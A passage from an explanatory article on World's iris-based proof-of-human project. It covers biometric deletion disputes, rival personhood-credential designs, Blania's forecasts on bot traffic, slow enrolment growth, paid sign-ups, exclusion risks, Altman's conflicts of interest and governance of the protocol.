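For ordinary accounts, this answers the company's argument. It works less well for one-off payments or polls, because someone could take part, delete their code, enrol again and take part a second time. World would have to extend the check to those uses or make people wait before enrolling again. It would also need a way to check every website for bans without learning which sites the person uses. But the project let users delete their codes for about five weeks in spring 2024, so it evidently thought it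 could operate with deletion for a time.

Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, replied that the decision concerned old practices the company had dropped. The system now splits each code into three pieces, according to Biometric Update. That alone doesn't answer the regulator's objection, which was more about who controls the pieces than how many there are. The regulator accepted that it might change its view on whether the Foundation could recombine the pieces if an independent organisation held some of them on its own authority, though its argument from purpose would still apply.

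A later judgment by the EU's highest court, in a case that didn't involve World, may help the company. Internet Policy Review's *A landmark ruling without a sequel* explains that the court assessed from the recipient's point of view whether data can identify someone. That could help an independent organisation that holds only one piece of data, useless on its own. It probably helps the Foundation less, since its system uses the pieces together to recognise people.

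Even good encryption leaves a long-term risk, because nobody can replace an iris as they would a stolen password. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, warns of this risk and of authoritarian governments using such a system to track people across borders. Patel said that turning a code back into a picture gives only coloured patterns, not an iris. But an attacker with the codes and a good enough photograph of someone's eyes could still compute a new code from the photograph and look for a match.

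### Buterin's two essays

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, took the need for proof of personhood seriously but worried about how World supplied it. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), he grouped his concerns under privacy, access, centralisation and security. One privacy concern was that someone who scanned your irises might be able to find out whether you had enrolled. Splitting the iris codes makes such a search harder for outsiders.

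Access depends on how many Orbs there are. Blania estimated in 2026 that it would take about 50,000 Orbs to put one within 15 minutes of people across the United States, and he admitted that the average person worldwide was still days away from one.

Buterin pointed out a centralisation risk: outsiders can't confirm that every Orb contains what its maker says it does. A manufacturer with a backdoor could create any number of fake people, and the rest of the system would accept them even if its software worked perfectly. Multi-party computation doesn't help here, because it compares whatever codes the Orbs send, including fake ones. His security concerns included hacked phones, people forced to enrol for someone else, and artificial eyes good enough to fool the scanner. He thought no method was perfect and favoured combining biometrics with networks of people who know one another.

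Vitalik Buterin's June 2025 essay *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (ZK stands for zero-knowledge) argues that strict limits of one ID per person can erode pseudonymity even if the cryptography works perfectly. Today someone can keep one account for colleagues and another for discussing an illness, but they would have to choose if a site allowed only one account per person. A government or employer could also force someone to hand over the secret on their phone, then use it to connect that person's accounts on different sites.

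Blania's definition of proof of human allows platforms to give each person "a limited number" of accounts. Doing so would deal with the first problem, but people could still be forced to reveal their secret. Buterin preferred having several kinds of ID, where a person can get a few extra identities but collecting many becomes increasingly expensive. He warned that even this would come to resemble one ID per person if a single provider gained almost the whole market.

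### Systems with more than one issuer

In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and other institutions proposed "personhood credentials", which share Blania's aim without depending on one device. A government, company or other trusted organisation would issue each person at most one credential. The holder could show a website that they were a real person without revealing their identity. The system could serve one community or the whole world, and it wouldn't have to use biometrics.

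a16z crypto's *On AI & personhood credentials* describes these credentials as one of the most promising defences against large-scale deception online. It belongs to the same firm that invested in World. Nouran Soliman, an MIT graduate student who worked on the paper, stressed a different point. She warned that concentrating power in one place "compromises democracy", MIT News reported.

Choudhuri and colleagues give such credentials a formal cryptographic basis in their 2026 framework. The credentials are meant to show that someone is real, unique and *reputable*, and optionally that they meet another condition, such as being a certain age. The design uses vouching, which Blania had rejected, but only after trusted authorities attest that each person is unique. This would stop an AI from creating a thousand new people to recommend, though it could still write a convincing recommendation.

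*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, which makes government IDs more private. It starts with a credential signed by an issuer. Several servers jointly turn the person's identifying details into a scrambled value. The same details always produce the same value, so duplicates can be found in a public register that doesn't list names. No single server can compute the value alone, so an outsider can't simply try every possible ID number and look for a match. This design answers much of Blania's privacy objection to government IDs but still excludes people who don't have one.

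People may also want different issuers for different purposes. In *Verifying Humanness* (Sharma, 2025), a user study, participants preferred governments to issue credentials for government services, but private companies, with oversight, to issue them for social media. One participant didn't want "another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram". Phil Windley, a writer on digital identity, wants public authorities to provide the foundation for all these credentials. According to Biometric Update, he argues that private companies can't supply the legal rights and accountability that people need when a system fails.

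With several issuers, people can choose whom to trust, and one company's failure doesn't shut everyone out. But a corrupt issuer can invent people, so a website that accepts credentials from ten issuers could admit fake people if any one of the ten is corrupt. Requiring credentials from two issuers would make fraud harder but exclude anyone who has only one. World ID could be among the accepted credentials, and it would be most useful to people whose governments haven't given them reliable identity documents, provided they can get to an Orb.

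## Whether proof of human is becoming essential, and who would control it

Blania has repeatedly put dates on his claim that the internet will need proof of human. The table shows how four of his forecasts stand in December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Window | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services will want a "human gate" | Late 2023 | About two years, now closed | A few services were testing one |
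| The internet will change very drastically | Spring 2025 | 12 to 24 months, open until spring 2027 | Bot traffic has grown quickly, but he set no measure |
| Platforms like X will be unusable without completely new technical solutions | Early 2026 | Months, or two years at most, so open until early 2028 | People still use X every day |
| AI will drive about 99.9% of internet traffic | Early 2026 | No date | Bots made 57.6% of web requests in June 2026 |

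The first forecast was too early. Halfway through 2025, TIME found that few online platforms supported World ID.

The second is too vague to fail, though its direction looks right. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, recorded more requests from bots than from humans for the first time in June 2026. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had expected this at the end of 2027 and then in early 2027, according to IBM's *The web’s top user?*

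If X survives, Blania can still defend the forecast he gave Sourcery by crediting new technical solutions. The best example in his favour is the closure of Digg, a site similar to Reddit. Nick Pickles, chief policy officer at Tools for Humanity, discussed it in an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (*Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, Bateman and Pickles, 2026). Pickles said that Digg's managers had expected bots and put up what they considered state-of-the-art defences, but the bots overwhelmed them.

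But Pickles also said he uses X every day, through the feed that shows only accounts he follows. Bateman had noticed far more AI-written junk on X and suspected that even some experts he follows were using AI to write their posts. Proof of human wouldn't remove that suspicion, since the experts are real people. X seems to have become worse for some users but is still usable.

### What bot traffic measures

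Cloudflare's figure is a poor measure of fake people because it counts HTTP requests, the messages sent to a server to get a page or data. Search engine crawlers send them to index sites, and scrapers send them to collect text. Neither needs an account or pretends to be a person. Rynne Whitnah of IBM said that, in this sense, bots have outnumbered humans for quite a long time.

AI assistants further increase the number of bot requests. Whitnah's colleague Sandi Besen pointed out that a research agent may run 20 searches to answer one question. If 100 people each ask such an agent one question instead of running one search themselves, websites receive 2,000 bot requests rather than 100 human ones, even though the number of people hasn't changed and nobody has been impersonated.

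For bots to make 99.9% of requests, as Blania predicts, they would have to make 999 for every human one. In June they made about 1.4, so the ratio would have to grow more than 700-fold. That growth could come entirely from legitimate AI assistants working for their owners, so reaching 99.9% wouldn't show that fake people had taken over. Websites would still need ways to limit how much each person's agents use, as Exa does with its free searches.

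To count fake people online, researchers have to work out who is behind each account. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who helped write the 2024 proposal for personhood credentials, describes how the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dropped a new logo after an online backlash. She says one analysis suggested that 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours were automated. This is much closer to Blania's worry, but it covers a single episode, and estimates like this depend on the kind of bot detection that he thinks is failing.

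### Growth by Blania's own yardstick

Blania told Sourcery that "everything below hundreds of millions doesn't mean much to us". World is still small by that standard. It aimed to verify 50 million people by the end of 2025 and reached a little over a third of that.

World Network passed 10 million verified humans in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. It had 12 million by May, a pace Blania admitted to TIME was well behind schedule. Eightco (2025), a company that buys WLD as an investment, announced a total of 16.9 million in late September. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reported about 17.9 million in April 2026. In June, *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) still put the total at nearly 18 million.

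On these figures, World gained around 800,000 people a month between January and September 2025, then only about 150,000 a month until April 2026. At the slower rate, it would take about 45 years to reach even 100 million. The September figure should be treated with some caution, because Eightco benefits if WLD rises and names the World Foundation among its investors. If that figure was too high, the slowdown was less sharp. Growth averaged about half a million a month over the eleven months from May 2025, and at that rate reaching 100 million would still take more than 13 years.

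Growth has been especially limited in the United States, where the company launched with the most fanfare. In spring 2025 it planned to bring 7,500 Orbs to American cities within a year. Axios cited a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that only about 1.1 million of World's users were in North America.

In June 2026 Tools for Humanity told staff it was cutting jobs. Gizmodo quoted an email linking the cuts to "the next step of our company strategy". Thubron (2026) writes in *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* that the company had also struggled to show how the Orb could bring in lasting revenue.

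Platforms may need proof of human even though it has grown slowly. People have little reason to enrol until websites accept the credential, and websites have little reason to accept it until many people hold one. Pickles gave another reason for delay. Someone at a bank told him that the bank knew CAPTCHAs no longer worked well but found it cheaper to absorb the losses than to rebuild its systems. If other companies reason the same way, they will adopt proof of human one by one, as their losses from bots exceed the cost of switching, which would be less dramatic than the internet breaking.

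### Partners, pilots and requirements

World announced a group of well-known partners in April 2026 and added financial firms in October. The arrangements vary a great deal.

| Partner or product | Stage | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Okta, a login company | Planned in April | A product for checking whether a human stands behind an agent |
| Docusign | In testing in April | Signers confirm that they are human |
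| Vercel, a software platform | Available since April | Developers can make an automated task wait for a human's approval |
| Tinder | Optional badge | Users in Japan, the US and some other markets can show that they have verified |
| Zoom | Badge, which a company can require on its own calls | The person's face is compared with their Orb photograph |
| Bain Capital and VanEck | Adopting in October | The firms keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff |
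| Concert Kit | Required for some tickets | Artists set tickets aside for verified people |

Tinder and Zoom don't require a World ID for an account. Tinder users who verified were offered five free boosts, which push their profile up the list, as a reward. The clearest requirement comes from concerts, where checking that each buyer is a different person is a good use of the technology. The musician Anderson .Paak reserved 1,000 tickets for verified people, and the system reportedly blocked more than 100,000 bot attempts, according to Birchall.

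According to World, Zoom's version instead compares three images: the photograph from the person's Orb visit, a new selfie and the video that others on the call can see. It doesn't check the sound. This guards against a deepfaked boss, but it only compares a person's face with their own earlier photograph, so it doesn't need a register of irises. An employer could make a similar check against a photograph taken on someone's first day, though the Orb's signed picture would be harder to fake.

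Nusca (2026) reported in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that companies can reserve the Zoom check for sensitive calls. The article presents the financial firms' adoption as a possible answer to fraud by AI agents. However, Bain Capital is not a wholly independent customer, because its crypto arm has invested in World.

Announcements also come before products are ready. World attached a note to its description of Okta's plans, warning customers not to base purchases on future features. It also had to deny any business relationship with Bruno Mars. World attributed the confusion to "some reports", but Birchall wrote that the company itself had promoted a partnership that the singer's team said had never been discussed with them.

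Interest in proof of human is broader than interest in World. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, has suggested that some form of it may become inevitable. In a survey that DiResta ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research group, over three quarters of people were willing to use such credentials for finance or medicine, but only about a quarter would use them on social media. That is awkward for Blania, because proof of uniqueness is most useful on social media.

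### Paying people to enrol

The number of people enrolled is also weak evidence of demand because World pays them. In a Seoul coffee shop, TIME met Wu Ruijun, a 20-year-old student who accepted the privacy notice without reading it. "I just came for the money," he said. Elsewhere in the city, Cho Jeong-yeon, 75, watched a friend enrol but decided the reward wasn't worth it, because nobody really knew how the company might use her iris.

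Payment raises harder questions in poorer places. A 2022 MIT Technology Review investigation examined how the company recruited its first half a million test users, many of them in developing countries. It reported that recruiters used deceptive marketing, and that the company collected more personal data than it acknowledged and failed to get meaningful informed consent. To someone on a very low income, $50 is a lot of money and arrives immediately, while the risks of a permanent biometric record are distant and hard to judge. The people least able to turn down the money helped build a network in which backers and staff hold a quarter of the tokens.

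Kenya suspended sign-ups in August 2023, after crowds queued in Nairobi for the tokens. In May 2025 its High Court ruled that the project had broken data protection law by failing to carry out a proper impact assessment and by using cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The court gave the project seven days to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya.

Brazil's data protection authority acted more narrowly. In January 2025 it banned the company from paying for iris scans, reasoning that payment could interfere with free consent, especially among vulnerable people. It upheld the ban when the company challenged it. A Brazilian parliamentary commission has also investigated Tools for Humanity and later extended its inquiry, Biometric Update reported. In February 2026 the publication covered a digital rights activist's argument that World's success in Latin America rests on dubious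 grounds.

There is a case for paying people to enroll, since adults accept money for riskier things, such as drug trials, and it would be odd to let only well-off people have the tokens. But drug trials have ethics committees, and researchers must explain the risks to each volunteer. A recruiter who earns more by enrolling more people has a reason to rush them. The dispute over deleting iris codes makes this worse, because someone who enrolled without understanding the terms may be unable to undo it fully.

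### When people can no longer refuse

Cho could turn the Orb down because she didn't need a World ID for anything. If Blania is right that the check will become basic infrastructure, refusing will be much harder. DiResta accepts that the agentic web needs personhood credentials but fears a system of compulsory checkpoints, in which each new demand for proof seems reasonable on its own.

The US Social Security number is a good precedent because it became a national identifier without anyone having to decide that Americans should have one. The government introduced it in 1936 to keep records for one benefit, and the card carried a notice that people should not use it for identification. In 1943 a presidential order told federal agencies to use it in new systems that needed an identifier. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, banks had to collect it from 1970, and private companies followed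 because nearly everyone had one.

Technical failures also become more serious when a credential is compulsory. DiResta notes that failed biometric checks in India's Aadhaar programme have reportedly stopped eligible people from receiving food rations. A person without usable eyes can't enrol through an iris scan, and someone without a smartphone can't use World's app. These people lose little while the credential only adds a badge to a dating profile, but they would lose a great deal if they needed it for work or public services.

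In *The Orb's Eye*, Annett, Keagle and Giordano (2025) discuss the national security risks of proof of personhood. The three scholars work at the US National Defense University but were giving their own views. They worry about "engineered exclusion", in which whoever controls the system keeps chosen people out of public discussion. They also point out that World joins an identity to a currency, so a government with power over both could reward or punish people automatically, by restricting payments as well as access. An enemy that compromised the network could use forged IDs to pass off large numbers of bots as citizens.

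Parts of their essay are speculative, including a suggestion that stolen biometric data could help someone design pathogens for particular targets. The essay also treats the data as more centralised than it is in World's design. The public list has no names, so an official couldn't simply look up a dissident and delete their entry. But it would be easy to exclude people before they enrol, by refusing to put Orbs where they live. Pickles said that some countries will choose a different model of the internet and that World won't operate there. If global platforms required a World ID, people in those countries would be shut out of them because of their governments' decisions.

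Pickles's main answer is that World won't be the only solution and that each service will choose how much proof it wants. A hairdresser might only ask whether a human authorised an agent's booking, while a hospital would need to know that the right patient had authorised it. World also lets services accept a selfie or government ID instead of an Orb visit, Axios reported. This reduces the risk of exclusion if services accept the alternatives. But a platform with a serious bot problem may have good reason to insist on the Orb, because the selfie check might let one person make several accounts.

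### Altman's two companies

Altman, who would gain influence from such a system as chairman of Tools for Humanity, is also chief executive of OpenAI, one of the companies making it more necessary. Birchall compares this to selling the cure after creating the disease, and notes that OpenAI released a much more convincing image generator in the spring of 2026, which probably increased the market for verification.

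Blania has close ties to OpenAI. He told Sourcery that he and Altman exchange weekly updates and are both involved in major decisions. They also co-founded Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers, and OpenAI was the largest investor in the company's $252 million first funding round. The same article reported that OpenAI had hired the creator of OpenClaw, an agent originally called Clawdbot. Blania says the agent's arrival led more platforms to ask World for help.

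When TIME asked Altman about the danger that AI would make it harder to trust anyone online, he said he was more interested in the good World could create than in having "to avoid the bot overrun or whatever". Pressed further, he agreed that the world will need ways to know what is "really human-authorized". That standard would suit OpenAI's interests, because it would let in the company's agents if they had a verified sponsor, whereas a web open only to humans would shut them out.

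The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't show that the problem is invented. Other companies and open-source developers would keep building agents even if Altman left either post. There is also no evidence that OpenAI has released anything to help World. The conflict matters more in deciding how far to trust Blania's forecasts and World's promises to give up control. It would be much more serious if OpenAI favoured World ID over rival credentials in its own products.

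### Who controls the protocol

Altman answers this worry by saying that the network will belong to its users. He told TIME it would be bad if "an early crew" had a lot of control over the protocol, the shared rules and software on which World ID runs. Tools for Humanity has promised to hand over control gradually. It would remain a business and could charge platforms fees, but other companies could build competing apps and Orbs. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, told Birchall that the protocol must belong to everyone.

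So far, World has opened its technology more than its decision-making. Any developer can add World ID to an app with open-source tools, and Pickles said that outside firms have audited the system. When Bateman asked him about centralisation, Pickles said the design keeps personal data on people's phones instead of in one database. That addresses the danger of a single hack well, but it doesn't settle who sets the rules for enrolment, approves new makers of Orbs or decides what happens to someone the system has wrongly rejected. Open designs don't resolve Buterin's objection either, because an outsider still can't confirm what is inside every Orb.

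Sharing control of the project is harder than sharing its code, and the company's own 2023 white paper, as TIME quotes it, called community governance "perhaps the most formidable challenge of the entire project". That summer, *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You’re A Real Person*, from the research firm Forrester, accepted the need in its title but found no clear path away from central control. It warned that votes for token holders would be easy to exploit unless the system was designed very carefully.

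If WLD tokens carried votes, a company could buy far more influence than any ordinary user, who receives only a small gift of tokens. Eightco, for example, launched a plan in September 2025 built around 800 million WLD. Since World's whole purpose is to count each person once, it could instead give every verified person one vote on how the network is run, although Idena's experience suggests that some people would sell their votes.

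Forrester also thought World ID was unlikely to be widely accepted, partly because governments wouldn't take it in place of their own IDs and partly because of its link to crypto. The partnerships with Zoom and Tinder suggest that Forrester was too pessimistic about private companies. Its complaint that the Orb's hardware and software were proprietary is also weaker now that the company has published much of the technology.

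Divya Siddarth, founder of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is more sympathetic. She told TIME that the internet will inevitably need some proof of humanity and that "something in this direction is necessary", despite World ID's problems. She sees a choice between a system that preserves privacy and a centralised one that would be a security nightmare and enable a lot of surveillance. World's cryptography puts it closer to the first. But Tools for Humanity still develops the protocol and the Orb, and its two best-known founders still make the major decisions together.
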